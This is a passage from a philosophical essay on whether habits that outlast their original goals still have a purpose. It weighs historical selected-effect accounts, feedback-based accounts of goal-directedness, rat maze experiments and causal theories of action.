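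This distinction is helpful, but it creates a problem for anyone who uses Dretske's account to explain acting from a desire. Another customer might have the same habit as the buyer and still want the news. For both customers, a desire for news helped form the link between the counter and the purchase. If this history were enough for acting from the desire, the buyer would be acting from a desire she no longer has. So if acting from a desire requires having it now, the history isn't enough.

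If the second customer's habit rests on a cached value, her continuing desire for the news helps to maintain it. But the desire could help maintain the habit over several months while remaining only a standing goal, without producing this morning's purchase.

### Does meaning do any of the work?

Dretske wanted to show that the content of a person's thoughts helps to explain what she does. Ludwig objects that, on Dretske's account, a thought gets its content too late to do this. An internal state C acquires its function, and so its meaning, only when learning makes it a cause of a movement M. C came to cause M because it indicated a condition F during learning, before it meant anything, so its meaning can't explain why.

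Ludwig supports the objection by putting Dretske's definition of meaning into the explanation it is supposed to provide. The result is roughly as follows:

- C causes M because C causes some movement because it indicated F.

This treats the fact that something has an explanation as the explanation itself. It is like saying that a road is wet because rain explains why it is wet. The rain made the road wet, not the fact that rain explains it. Dretske could avoid the problem by dropping the explanatory part of the definition, so that C represents whatever it indicated in the past. But nearly everything has indicated something, so nearly everything would then represent something.

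In a comment on an earlier version of Ludwig's paper, Dretske replied that meaning can be relevant to an explanation by pointing to the features that did the causing. This is a reasonable defence of the way we talk. If someone says that her skin is sore because it's sunburnt, we learn what damaged it, although it would be just as sore if a lamp had caused the same damage. Describing a state by what it means could similarly help us identify which part of its history matters. But Ludwig replies that a pointer to a cause is not itself a cause, and asks why we don't simply mention what the state used to indicate. If Dretske aimed to show that meaning makes a causal difference, he gives up that aim with this reply.

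Hofmann and Schulte (2014), in *The structuring causes of behavior*, argue that the structuring causes are facts of co-instantiation (roughly, that two conditions occurred together) rather than facts about indication. Suppose deliveries to the café were unreliable, but by luck a newspaper was on the rack on each of the fifty mornings when the buyer was forming her habit. Her perceptual state didn't guarantee that a paper would be there, so it didn't indicate this in Dretske's strict sense. Yet she would have learned the habit just as well, because the state and the paper occurred together each time.

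These criticisms do much less to weaken the claim that a habit's history gives it a purpose. That claim depends on what buying the paper led to on those fifty mornings, whether or not any of the buyer's states meant something. But the criticisms do limit how we should understand the claim. If we say that she buys the paper because the purpose of buying it is to get the news, "purpose" summarises a causal history rather than naming a further cause at work this morning.

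Ludwig's other main objection is also weaker when applied to habits. A belief can lead to many different acts, depending on what else the person believes and wants. Someone who thinks you have insulted him may hit you, insult you back, plan his revenge or do nothing. Learning that connects one state to one movement can't explain this variety. But a habit is a connection of this kind, so Dretske's account could be right about habits even if it is wrong about reasons.

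### From evolution to learning

Selected-effect theories of function give the historical claim a more general basis. On these theories, a trait's function is the effect that explains why selection kept it. One hypothesis is that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies, which helped striped zebras leave more offspring. If so, deterring flies is a function of the stripes, but entertaining tourists is not.

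Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, gives three reasons for accepting such a theory. It separates functions from lucky accidents, such as a nose holding up glasses. It shows how mentioning a trait's effect can explain why the trait exists. And because it makes function depend on history, it allows a trait to have a function that it can't now perform, as a broken arm does. The newspaper habit after the redesign is similar, since the purchase may still have the function of getting the news although it can no longer do so.

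The extension to learning goes back at least to William Wimsatt in 1972, one of several earlier theorists whom Garson cites. An animal in a box might run, jump or pull a lever. Only pulling the lever brings food, so the animal comes to pull it more often than it runs or jumps. The food explains why lever-pulling prevailed, just as deterring flies explains why stripes prevailed. Producing food is therefore the function of pulling the lever, even if none of the animal's ancestors ever saw a lever.

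Theorists disagree about what makes learning a case of selection. Ruth Millikan requires something like copying, and thinks each performance of a learned behaviour is a copy of earlier ones. Garson doubts this, because learning seems to preserve one disposition at the expense of others without copying anything. He argues that copying is unnecessary, and his generalised theory defines a function of a trait as an activity that contributed to its differential reproduction or retention within a population. A response that outlasts its competitors because of what it achieves would therefore have a function.

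Millikan has another way of assigning functions to learned behaviour. She distinguishes direct functions, which a thing has through its own line of copies, from derived functions, which it has because something with a direct function produced it in the right way. Evolution may have given the capacity to learn habits the direct function of adapting people to their circumstances. A particular habit would then have the derived function of adapting its owner to the circumstances that shaped it. Butterfill's claim that habitual processes exist to enable agents to bring about rewarding outcomes has a similar structure. Millikan's account avoids the dispute about copying, but it makes a habit's purpose depend on the evolutionary purpose of a general capacity, whereas on Garson's account it depends only on the habit's own history.

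The main objection to Garson's theory is that it implies functions where there are none. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but withstanding erosion isn't what their hardness is for. Garson first replied that rocks on a beach don't form a population, because one rock's survival doesn't affect another's. Critics then described rocks that do affect one another, such as those in a rockfall or a rock tumbler, where the hard ones wear down the soft. In a later paper, Garson accepts that one version of this criticism requires a substantive revision of the theory.

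The criticism suggests that his definition is too broad, but it gives little reason to exclude learned behaviour. The responses a person might make to a cue compete with each other, since someone who spends her change on a pastry may have none left for a newspaper. The older theory, which requires copying, also faces counterexamples, including clay crystals that may undergo a form of natural selection.

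A more relevant doubt is that the newspaper habit may not have begun with trial and error. The buyer already knew what newspapers contain, so she probably didn't try various acts at the counter to see which would inform her. She bought the first paper to get the news, and she would presumably have stopped if the first few had been useless. The news therefore helped to sustain the behaviour, but it may have done so by satisfying her goal, without strengthening the habit directly.

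### Consequences and mere repetition

Repetition alone may be enough to form a habit. If so, the habit-forming process itself doesn't select behaviour for its consequences.

Garson makes a similar distinction about the brain. If experimenters cover one of a kitten's eyes from birth, most neurons in its visual cortex come to respond only to the other eye. Covering both eyes doesn't produce this change, so lack of use can't be the whole explanation. The connections from the open eye seem to displace those from the covered eye, and Garson holds that the surviving connections acquire a new function. But connections can also grow stronger because one neuron often activates another, a principle known as Hebb's rule. Garson thinks that this process alone can at most amplify existing functions, not create new ones, because it involves no selection.

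In some models of habits formed by repetition, strengthening one response weakens the others, which could be seen as a form of selection. But the winning response wins because the person performed it more often. If its function is whatever caused it to win, its only function is to occur, which doesn't explain what the response is for.

We therefore need to know why the person kept repeating the act. The simplest case is the customer who drums on the counter whenever the coffee machine runs. No consequence of the drumming explains why she still does it, so it has no selected effect, even if it now gets her served sooner.

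The newspaper buyer is a harder case if repetition formed her habit. The news didn't strengthen the habit directly, but it kept her coming back until she had repeated the purchase many times. One could say that getting the news is an indirect selected effect, since without the news there would have been no habit, or that the news explains only why she performed the act, while repetition explains why the disposition survived. Garson's definition covers whatever contributed to a trait's retention, which is broad enough to include the indirect contribution. But his remark about Hebb's rule suggests that repetition preserves a purpose the act already had from her goal and doesn't create one. Once she has abandoned the goal, it isn't obvious that any purpose remains to be preserved.

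A behaviour clearly has a selected effect only if it was kept because of its consequences. The experiments support repetition as one source of habit but leave the role of reward less certain, so we can't assume that every habit left over from a past goal has a selected effect. To show that one does, we need evidence that the person would have dropped the behaviour, or developed a different one, if the outcome hadn't followed.

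### A habit put to a new use

Suppose the buyer has no use for the news but starts giving the paper to a neighbour, whose thanks please her. The habit now produces something else she values, but that alone doesn't give it a new purpose. If she would have gone on buying the paper anyway, the neighbour's thanks are a lucky by-product, like a nose's support for glasses. The thanks become a selected effect only when they help keep the habit going.

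A habit that rests on a cached value shows how one purpose could gradually replace another. Assume that the neighbour's thanks are worth as much to her as the news once was, and that each purchase still moves the value a tenth of the way towards the latest reward. The total barely changes, but its sources do:

| Purchases since the change | Value left from the news | Value added by the thanks | Total |
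|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.995 | 0 | 0.995 |
| 10 | 0.347 | 0.651 | 0.998 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.995 | Almost 1 |

After ten purchases, both outcomes help explain the habit's strength, and on a selected-effect theory a trait can have more than one function. After fifty, the news still explains how the habit began, but almost none of its present strength. The traditional theory bases functions on recent selection, as Garson notes in his later paper, so by then the function would be pleasing the neighbour.

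A theory based on recent selection also suggests how long a purpose can outlast its result. When the newspaper stops printing news, getting the news remains the purpose of buying it for as long as past news still explains the habit. This period need not end on an exact date. But if repetition alone now maintains the habit, the theory implies that the purpose eventually lapses while the behaviour continues unchanged.

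### A goal that was never achieved

The man with the inbox never received the job offer he was hoping for. An effect that never occurred can't have kept the behaviour going, so getting job offers isn't the function of his checking. If he came to check his inbox rather than do something else because checking gave him relief from difficult work, then that relief is its function.

So a historical theory can give a behaviour a purpose that the person never had. His first checks were for the sake of an offer because he was trying to get one. Once the habit took over, the purpose of checking became something he had been getting all along, perhaps without noticing. Inferring the habit's purpose from the goal that started it would be a mistake in this case, at least by the standard of selected effects.

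Now suppose that checking never brought him relief either, and that he repeated it only because he hoped for an offer, until difficult work could trigger it. The habit then came from a goal but has no selected effect. It also isn't goal directed in the historical sense, because checking never tended to produce an offer. His hope explains how the behaviour started but doesn't give it a purpose now. This is Nissen's problem about impossible goals applied to habits, and a defender of the historical view should probably accept that the habit has no purpose. The man's hope gave the checking its aim while it lasted, and there is no past success to give it one now that the hope is gone.

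Success doesn't have to be frequent, however. If one email in a hundred had brought him paid work, and those emails had kept him checking, bringing in work could be a function of the habit even though most checks failed.

### Bad habits

A habit can have a function and still be bad for the person who has it. Checking email may relieve the man for a minute but keep him from being promoted. On the selected-effects account, the habit works properly whenever it brings relief. It malfunctions if checking starts to make him more anxious, even if the anxiety gets him back to work. Garson stresses that functions are normative only in the sense that something can fail to do what it has the function of doing, which has nothing to do with values.

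Learned functions can also conflict with evolved ones. Garson's example in the later paper is the brain's reward system, which may have the evolved function of pursuing food and sex. Through learning, it may acquire the function of pursuing cocaine instead of either. Fagerberg has objected that a theory shouldn't set conflicting standards for the same thing. Garson replies that the conflict is an interesting implication of his theory. He adds that the traditional theory allows conflicts too, because selection among individuals can favour a trait that selection among groups opposes, as may happen with sexual aggression in water striders.

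Garson's reply seems right, and it helps to describe what is wrong with some bad habits. Drug-seeking can have a purpose because of what reinforced it, even when it prevents the person from getting most of what they want and need. So a habit's having a purpose doesn't mean that it secretly benefits the person, and it isn't a reason to keep the habit.

### A duplicate with no history

Suppose lightning happens to produce an exact physical duplicate of the newspaper buyer. The next morning the duplicate orders coffee and picks up a newspaper. Her behaviour and everything in her brain that produces it are the same as the buyer's. But no earlier purchase shaped her habit, so on the historical view her purchase has no purpose.

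The example is a version of Swampman, a thought experiment that *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* discusses as a challenge to Millikan, Dretske and others who hold that a mental state's content depends on its history. Ludwig uses a similar case against Dretske. He argues that if we became convinced that someone had existed for only five minutes, we would still explain her actions by citing her reasons. Ordinary explanations of action therefore can't be explanations of how someone's behaviour was learned. Ludwig considers the reply that a person with no past couldn't have thoughts, and answers that the person could instead be thirty years old, as long as learning hadn't formed her dispositions in the way Dretske describes.

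This is a strong argument about reasons. If the duplicate wants the news and thinks the paper will contain it, it would be perverse to deny that she buys the paper to get the news just because she has no history. But in that case a present goal explains the purchase. To test the historical view of habits, we have to imagine a duplicate who has no interest in the news and reaches for the paper only because ordering coffee triggers the movement. Coffee has this effect on her only because lightning happened to arrange her that way, so it is much less obvious that her purchase has a purpose.

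Garson can also reply that function is a historical property, like being a sibling or an igneous rock. An exact copy of someone's brother isn't thereby a brother. And because Garson's definition is a theoretical one, like chemists' definition of water as H₂O, our reactions to an imaginary case don't settle whether it is correct. This reply is reasonable, but its drawback is that nobody could discover the purpose of a behaviour by examining the agent as she is now, however thoroughly. Anyone who thinks the duplicate's purchase has a purpose must find it in something that she and the original share, such as the way their behaviour is organised.

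The duplicate would soon acquire a learned purpose. If the news pleased her, each purchase would help maintain the habit, and after a few weeks her own history would explain why she still had it.

### Functions, expectations and goals

A selected effect explains why a behaviour exists, but the agent needn't represent that effect. Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, calls such an effect a mere function and contrasts it with a goal, which the agent represents and which regulates what she does. He thinks psychologists often wrongly treat any purposeful behaviour as evidence of a conscious or unconscious intention.

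Between functions and goals he places learned expectations. In what he calls an anticipatory classifier, a condition activates an action together with an expectation of its result:

- condition → action + expected result

If the expected result occurs, it strengthens the rule. When someone brakes automatically, they expect the car to slow down, perhaps without being aware of it. But in a classifier the process begins with the condition, and the expectation only accompanies the response, whereas in goal-driven action the agent begins with the goal and looks for an action that will achieve it.

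Castelfranchi's distinctions suggest how three buyers with the same habit might react on finding that the paper no longer contains news:

| What the news is to the buyer | What she represents | Likely reaction |
|---|---|---|
| A function of the habit | Nothing about the news | No surprise, though the habit may weaken over time |
| A learned expectation | The news, as what usually follows | Surprise, but no search for news elsewhere |
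| A goal | The news, as something to bring about | A search for news elsewhere |

Someone can expect an outcome without pursuing it. A buyer who is surprised by the missing news evidently expected it, but she may not have wanted it. Castelfranchi uses this distinction to explain why people persist in behaviour they would rather give up. An anxious person who avoids company may act on a learned expectation of relief. On his view, a learned rule has overridden her intention; she isn't secretly calculating that relief is worth the loneliness. She may then invent reasons for what she did.

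He also describes how an intentional act can turn into a classifier. A learner driver decides to stop at a red light, and with practice the light alone makes her stop. The original purpose, he writes, "remains inactive and implicit". Most drivers still want to avoid accidents, and this inactive goal could become active again, for example when an ambulance comes up behind them at a red light and they have to decide what to do. But the newspaper buyer who has lost interest in the news doesn't have even an inactive goal of getting it, so the purpose of the habit could be implicit only in its history.

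A behaviour's history can therefore give it a purpose without giving the agent a goal, because a selected effect, unlike a goal, need not be anything the agent represents or values. The purchase of the paper may be for getting the news even if the buyer has no interest in the news and doesn't know why she keeps buying it.

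## Whether a behaviour's present organisation gives it a purpose

The newspaper buyer's duplicate has no past, so if her purchase has a purpose, it must come from how she is organised now. Some philosophers and scientists have looked for purpose in present organisation since the 1940s. They wanted to explain what a falcon chasing its prey has in common with a missile chasing its target, although natural selection shaped the falcon and engineers built the missile.

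### Correction by feedback

In a 1943 paper, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed that purposeful behaviour depends on negative feedback. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) explains that such a system continually modifies its behaviour in response to input from its surroundings, including the results of its own actions. A thermostat, for example, runs the heater until the room is warm enough, and the warmth then makes the thermostat switch the heater off. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) reports that many people regard the 1943 paper as the cornerstone of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines.

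On this view, a system's origin doesn't determine whether it has a goal. Rosenblueth and Wiener later pointed out that a weapon could be organised to kill innocent people even if its designer had intended something else. Its behaviour would then have a goal that nobody gave it. A system that came about by accident could have a goal too, so the duplicate could have one despite its lack of a past.

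The buyer's original interest in the news is like a designer's intention. It explains how she came to have the habit, but getting the news is the habit's purpose now only if something in her present behaviour is organised around getting it.

### Persistence and plasticity

Later theorists, including Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950 and Ernest Nagel in 1961, tried to describe this organisation more generally. Tugby summarises their approach using two conditions:

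- Persistence: when something disturbs the system, within a certain range, the system makes changes that keep it on course for the outcome.
- Plasticity: the system reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes.

A disturbance is anything that would prevent the outcome if the system didn't compensate for it. A falcon meets both conditions, since it can reach its prey from anywhere in a field and changes course when the prey runs. So does the human body, which stays at about 37°C in different climates and through sudden changes in the weather.

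Neither condition mentions a goal, a desire or a representation, because Nagel and the others wanted to explain goal-directedness in purely causal terms. Psychologists who look for variable means treat them as evidence of a goal hidden in the agent, but for Nagel, being goal-directed just is reaching an outcome by variable means despite disturbances.

Suppose the buyer finds the rack empty and walks to the next kiosk, or reads the news on her phone if the kiosk is shut. Her behaviour is both persistent and plastic with respect to getting the news. If she leaves with her coffee when the rack is empty, her behaviour is neither persistent nor plastic with respect to that goal.

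### Objections to the criteria

Some behaviour never reaches its goal. Rosenblueth and his colleagues themselves described a machine that keeps overshooting its target and never recovers. If we can attribute a goal only after seeing a system achieve it in several ways, this machine has no goal, and neither does someone digging for treasure that doesn't exist.

If we instead say that a system has a goal when it would reach that goal in the right circumstances, it is hard to say which goal it has, as Israel Scheffler had already shown in 1963. A cat crouches at a mousehole and no mouse comes out. It would have chased a mouse, but it would also have gone after a bowl of cream, and it isn't crouching there to get cream.

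Tugby gives further counterexamples. The cat might be waiting for a mouse even though its owner would distract it with salmon as soon as a mouse appeared. Someone can have the goal of unlocking a door but be ready to give up if the lock looks intimidating. A bird of prey may try to kill but consistently only wound, so that it behaves exactly as if wounding were its goal. Adding the condition that there are no obstacles doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can list every possible obstacle. If an obstacle is just whatever prevents the outcome, we are left with the trivial claim that the outcome would occur unless something prevented it.

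A system can also reach several outcomes at once. Whichever kiosk the buyer ends up at, she gets the news, spends money and gets ink on her fingers, so the criteria seem to count all three as goals. An observer can often separate them by changing the circumstances. If she takes a free copy, she wasn't trying to spend money, and if she reads the news on her phone when the shops are shut, she wasn't after the ink. But this doesn't work for outcomes that no change in circumstances could separate.

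A ball in a bowl poses another problem. Wherever we release the ball, it comes to rest at the bottom, and if we push it up the side, it rolls back. Its behaviour seems both plastic and persistent, but few people would say that the ball has a goal.

A defender can reply that the ball doesn't compensate for anything. The slope and gravity determine its path throughout, whereas a thermostat has a sensor and a heater that could have been connected differently. The ball also copes badly with other disturbances, since a small ridge can stop it halfway down, while a falcon flies around a tree. These replies make the ball a much poorer example of goal-directedness than the falcon, though they don't establish a sharp line between the two. A sharp line is less necessary if goal-directedness comes in degrees, as Tugby suggests it may.

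Tugby himself proposes that we stop trying to reduce goals to patterns of behaviour. He compares goal-directedness with dispositions such as fragility. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, and some philosophers regard dispositions as real properties, or powers, directed towards an effect whether or not it occurs. Goal-directedness could be a power of this kind, found in complex systems that can pursue an outcome flexibly and persistently. The overshooting machine would then have a goal just as an unbroken glass is fragile. Tugby admits that it is unclear whether this works for impossible goals, so the treasure hunter remains a problem.

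The proposal explains how there can be a fact about which goal the cat has, but it doesn't make that fact easier to discover. We would still have to vary the circumstances and see what the cat does. We also can't learn much about a habit's purpose from a power unless the power is flexible. The buyer's habit is a disposition to reach for a paper when she orders coffee. If every disposition had its effect as a goal, her habit would have the goal of reaching for a paper, and we still wouldn't know whether its purpose is to get the news.

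### The cross-shaped maze

An experiment with rats shows how these criteria apply to a habit. In 1943, the psychologist Clark Hull advised his colleagues to think of an animal as a robot so that they would not explain its behaviour by purposes. Edward Tolman thought animals did act on purposes and expectations. Researchers began using cross-shaped mazes to settle the dispute, as Goodman (2021) recounts in *Place vs. Response Learning*.

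A cross-shaped maze has arms pointing north, south, east and west. During training, the north arm is closed, the rat always starts at the end of the south arm, and the food is always in the west arm. The rat can find it by learning where the food is or by learning to turn left. Both methods lead to the same arm, so training doesn't reveal which one the rat is using. The experimenters then start it from the north arm instead. If it heads for the same place, it turns right and enters the west arm. If it repeats the left turn, it enters the east arm, which has never contained food.

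Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of hippocampus or caudate-nucleus with lidocaine*, gave rats four training trials a day for 14 days. They tested the rats once from the opposite arm on Day 8, after 28 training trials, and again on Day 16, after 56. Three minutes before each test, they injected either saline or lidocaine, an anaesthetic that temporarily blocks activity in brain tissue. The injections went into the hippocampus, which is important for memory of places, or the dorsolateral caudate nucleus, part of the striatum.

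| Injection before the test | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Saline | Went to the place | Repeated the turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference | Repeated the turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Went to the place | Went to the place |

Most rats in each group made these choices. For example, Asem and Holland, in *Immediate Response Strategy and Shift to Place Strategy in Submerged T-Maze*, later found the same shift in 16 rats working for food. On their first test, 12 went to the place and four repeated the turn. On their last, three went to the place and 13 repeated the turn.

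The bottom row of the table shows the most important result. By Day 16, untreated rats were repeating a turn that took them away from the food, but rats with a silenced caudate nucleus went to the right place. They couldn't have learned the location in the three minutes after the injection, and the old left turn would have taken them the wrong way, so they must have remembered the location from training. The untreated rats presumably remembered it too, but a process that depended on the caudate nucleus determined which way they turned. In *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain*, Packard says that silencing this area "un-masked" the memory of the place.

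Most of the earlier research on brain damage and devaluation showed that damage could prevent a habit from taking over. In this experiment the habit had already taken over, and the more flexible behaviour returned when the researchers silenced the area the habit depended on. Packard also describes a later experiment in which injections of glutamate, a chemical brain cells use to signal to each other, strengthened one kind of memory or the other. Rats injected in the hippocampus after early training sessions still went to the place on Day 16, while those injected in the caudate nucleus were already repeating the turn on Day 8.

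But a rat can know where food is without having food as a goal. Kosaki, Pearce and McGregor tested this in *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus-maze* by changing the food's value. They trained 24 rats to find chocolate pellets in a similar maze, then tested each rat twice, after it had spent an hour eating either ordinary food or the pellets. After ordinary food, 14 went to the place and 10 repeated the turn. After the pellets, only six went to the place and the other 18 repeated the turn. So going to the place depended on what the food was worth to the rats.

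The result is less clear about the turn. The rats could choose between only two arms, so a rat avoiding the unwanted pellets would have entered the same arm as a rat acting out of habit. But in a second experiment, rats with hippocampal damage relied on the turn whether or not the food had lost its value, which fits the habit explanation better. Packard and McGaugh's rats probably recovered a response that was goal-directed in Dickinson's sense, though the researchers didn't devalue the food to check.

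The shift from place to turn is less dependable than the original experiment suggests. *Knockdown of zif268 in the Posterior Dorsolateral Striatum* reports that 12 rats split evenly between place and turn on Day 8 and again on Day 16, although eight had switched in between. Asem and Holland found the reverse order in rats that had to swim to a hidden platform. On the first test, eight of ten rats in one group and eight of 12 in another repeated the turn, but by the end of longer training, 21 of 24 went to the place.

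So practice doesn't always make behaviour more rigid. But the argument for retained knowledge requires only that rats have both kinds of learning, whichever comes first. *Place versus response learning revisited* also found strong learning of both kinds in well-trained rats.

### Where the two views disagree

On Day 8, the untreated rats made a different turn when started from a new point and reached the food's usual location, so their behaviour was plastic with respect to the food. On Day 16, they made the turn they had used from the original starting point and missed that location, so the turn was not plastic in this way.

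The historical view leads to a different conclusion about Day 16. Turning left had led to food in training, which is presumably why the rats kept doing it. On a view like Wright's, the turn is therefore for getting food, even though it fails to get food on the test.

| Case | Purpose based on history | Purpose based on present organisation |
|---|---|---|
| A rat goes to where the food was | Getting food | Getting food |
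| A rat repeats the turn and misses the food | Getting food | Not getting food |
| The buyer has lost interest in the news but still buys the paper, a habit the news kept going | Getting the news | Not getting the news |
| The buyer's duplicate wants the news and looks for it in different ways | None | Getting the news |

The two views agree about a learned behaviour that still adjusts to reach its original goal, but disagree about a habit that has outlasted its goal. Further experiments on the rat wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because someone could know exactly which brain area produced the turn and what had reinforced it, and still have to decide whether the turn was for food.

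They can sometimes avoid the disagreement by being clear about what they are judging. In their training trials, Asem and Holland let a rat carry on after choosing the wrong arm until it found the right one. Such a rat makes a rigid first turn but persists over the whole trial. We can say that it is looking for food even though its first turn isn't organised around finding it. Similarly, a buyer who reaches for the usual paper without thinking may search for another when she finds the rack empty. Her reach may be a rigid habit even if her morning as a whole is organised around getting the news.

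### How far ordinary habits adjust

Few everyday habits are as rigid as a single turn in a maze. If the café moves the newspaper rack half a metre, the buyer reaches to where it is now. If someone is in the way, she reaches around them. A driver who absent-mindedly takes the road to work still brakes for pedestrians and steers around parked cars.

These adjustments rely on the kind of feedback that Rosenblueth and his colleagues described, and they give the habit an end of its own. The buyer's behaviour is plastic and persistent with respect to getting a paper into her hand, but neither with respect to getting the news, because she would pick up the paper just as readily if it contained only puzzles. The present organisation of her habit therefore gives it a purpose, but a much narrower one than its history does.

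How narrow the purpose is depends on how far the adjustment extends, which an observer can test by blocking the behaviour at successive stages. If the rack is empty and she asks the barista for a copy, her behaviour is organised around having the paper. If the barista has none and she looks up the headlines, it is organised around the news, and it starts to look as though the goal is still active. Habits raise the question of lost goals when the adjustment stops early.

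### Habits that sustain themselves

Another account also explains a habit's purpose by its present organisation, but locates that purpose in the habit itself. The philosophers Xabier Barandiaran and Ezequiel Di Paolo object to defining habits as rigid links between stimuli and responses. They propose modelling habits as "self-sustaining behavioral neurodynamic patterns" (quoted in Echarte, 2014, *Teleological markers*). Performing a habit changes the neural connections that produce it, which makes the agent more likely to perform it again. Barandiaran and Di Paolo also hold that agents spontaneously develop preferences by forming habits.

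The repetition rule described earlier isn't their model, but it can show how a pattern might sustain itself. If the buyer buys the paper with probability p, her habit strength H changes on average as follows, where α is again the learning rate:

- change in H = pα(1 − H) − (1 − p)αH = α(p − H)

So the habit grows stronger when p is greater than H and weaker when p is less than H. Suppose p = H² / (H² + (1 − H)²), so that a strong habit prevails even more often than its strength alone would suggest. Then p is greater than H when H is between 0.5 and 1, and less than H when H is between 0 and 0.5. If H is 0.8 and α is 0.1, two mornings of buying a pastry instead reduce H to about 0.65, and the habit then tends to recover. Five such mornings reduce H to about 0.47, and the habit then tends to fade.

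A habit like this compensates for small disturbances to its strength. On this kind of account, the norm by which it succeeds or fails is its own continuation. A purchase goes well if it helps keep the buyer buying papers, and badly if it makes the habit more likely to die out.

The goal that started the habit then has no special role in determining what counts as a failure. She began the habit because she wanted the news, but once repetition alone sustains it, a newspaper without news is not a failure. It might be a failure, though, if the café closes for a fortnight and she buys pastries elsewhere. For the man who checks his email, the norm is to keep checking, whatever he once hoped to find. Even the customer who drums on the counter has a habit with a norm, although no goal or benefit ever explained the drumming.

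The original outcome could still matter if it remains part of the loop. If the news keeps rewarding the buyer, and she would gradually stop buying the paper without it, the news helps to sustain the pattern. But it matters because of what it contributes now, and the neighbour's thanks could take its place without ending the pattern.

A critic can object that this attributes norms to too many things. In the example above, H returns towards 1 after a small disturbance for much the same reason that a ball rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. Defenders can reply that a ball is still a ball when it stops rolling, whereas a habit that nobody performs eventually ceases to exist. A candle flame also exists only while it burns, though, and it sustains itself by melting the wax that feeds it, but hardly anyone thinks that it succeeds at something by continuing to burn.

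Nahas raises a deeper problem for feedback accounts that also applies here. He argues that a goal must originate in an agent to whom we can ascribe it, and that these accounts leave the agent out. Organisms are agents because their many activities fit together into a way of life. The buyer is an agent in this sense, but her newspaper habit isn't. A defender could say that a habit gets its norm from how well it fits with her other habits. This is more plausible, but it means giving up the idea that a habit's own continuation is enough to give it a norm, since a habit can sustain itself very well while disrupting everything else she does.

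Drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Echarte thinks that automatic behaviour can be voluntary if the agent arranged it long ago, even if she has since forgotten doing so. In a similar way, an alarm clock carries out the goal of the person who set it while she sleeps. This restores the connection between the habit and the goal that formed it, but only by relying on the past again. The account also works best while the person still wants what she arranged. If she changes jobs, no longer needs to get up at six and forgets to switch off the alarm, it will still carry out her old plan.

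## Whether a habitual act is done for the agent's reasons

Even if the newspaper buyer's purchase has the purpose of getting the news, because past news kept the habit going, we can still ask whether she herself buys the paper to get the news. An alarm clock that nobody has switched off may still carry out somebody's plan, but it has no reasons for ringing, whereas she has reasons for much of what she does. Whether getting the news is her reason for buying the paper matters when someone blames her for buying it and she replies that it's just a habit.

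### The causal account and the problem of habit

In 1963, the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that people act for a reason when a desire and a belief cause what they do. For example, a woman buys a newspaper because she wants the news and believes that the paper will provide it. Her desire and belief show why the purchase appealed to her and identify what caused it. Douskos (2017) explains in *Habit and Intention* that later versions of this "standard story" add intentions. An intention is a commitment to a plan, and it starts, sustains and guides the act.

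The same event can be intentional under one description and not under another. When the buyer picks up a paper, she also gets ink on her fingers, but not intentionally. On the causal account, an event that isn't intentional under any description merely happens to her, like a sneeze, and isn't an action.

The mental states also have to cause the act in the right way. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on his rope, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause his grip to loosen and would justify letting go in his eyes, but he doesn't let go for that reason.

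Habits create a problem for this account, because the following claims can't all be true:

1. What a person does is an action only if a suitable desire and belief, or an intention, causes it in the right way.
2. Habitual acts are actions.
3. When a cue triggers a habitual act directly, no such mental state causes it.

Claim 3 restates Wood and Neal's principle that no goal mediates between the cue and the response. If claims 2 and 3 are both true, the causal account is false, or at least doesn't cover every kind of action.

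One response is to weaken claim 2. Douskos reports that Wayne Wu, who supports the causal account, denies that habitual acts are intentional. But someone getting dressed for work, unlike someone sneezing, usually knows what she is doing and why, and other people hold her responsible for it.

Douskos thinks earlier discussions missed the main difficulty because they didn't separate habit from skill. A skill explains how someone does something, while a habit explains why she does it now. A person who decides to tie her shoelaces doesn't intend each pull of the lace. Randolph Clarke, another defender of the causal account, can reply that her intention to tie them sets off the processes that control the pulls. But when a habit starts the whole activity, there may be no such intention.

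The buyer does intend to get a coffee, and ordering it triggers the purchase of the paper. That isn't enough to make the purchase intentional, because buying a paper is not a way of getting coffee. Markos Valaris has raised a similar objection to Clarke's reply. Intending to perform a skilled act may also raise a person's heart rate, but she doesn't raise it intentionally.

### Intentions the agent doesn't notice

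Clarke rejects claim 3. In his example, Sam has a policy of shaving on workdays because he wants to look clean-shaven. When he finishes breakfast, he acquires an intention to shave without having to think about it. His habit works by producing this intention, which then causes and guides the shaving. Similarly, the newspaper buyer might have a policy of keeping up with events, so that ordering coffee gives her an intention to buy a paper.

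Experiments on implicit goals provide some evidence about whether these goals exist. Douskos argues that even if they do, they can't explain everything that habits explain. Suppose a driver sets out for a friend's house but absent-mindedly takes the road to work. If an intention to drive to work were causing and guiding her behaviour, she would be driving there intentionally. She isn't, so the habit must be able to take her there without that intention. Since her state at that moment need not differ from her state on an ordinary working day, the habit could also take her to work without the intention on those days.

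A defender could say that the habit gave the driver an intention that conflicted with her plan. Douskos replies that a person's intentions have to be consistent with their other intentions and beliefs, and the driver may even know that the road to work is closed. This reply isn't decisive, because consistency may be a standard intentions should meet rather than a condition for being an intention. Douskos accepts that people can have inconsistent intentions when they reason badly. But the defender still has to say that the driver went to work intentionally, which is hard to believe of someone who will be dismayed when she sees the office.

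Douskos also asks where these automatic intentions would stop. If each step of a morning routine needs one, it's unclear why each finger movement in tying a shoelace doesn't. If the finger movements don't need intentions because they are automatic, putting on shoes and getting dressed shouldn't need them either. The whole routine then becomes one simple act, and we can no longer say that the person gets dressed *because* she is going to work.

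His final objection is that many habits don't come from policies. Sam may always shave his right cheek first without ever having noticed. He may also keep putting sugar in his tea after deciding to stop for his health. Douskos thinks Sam can still add it intentionally, although he has no policy of doing so. Clarke could reply that if Sam adds the sugar without noticing, he makes a slip like the driver's, and if he notices and carries on, he probably wants sweet tea at that moment.

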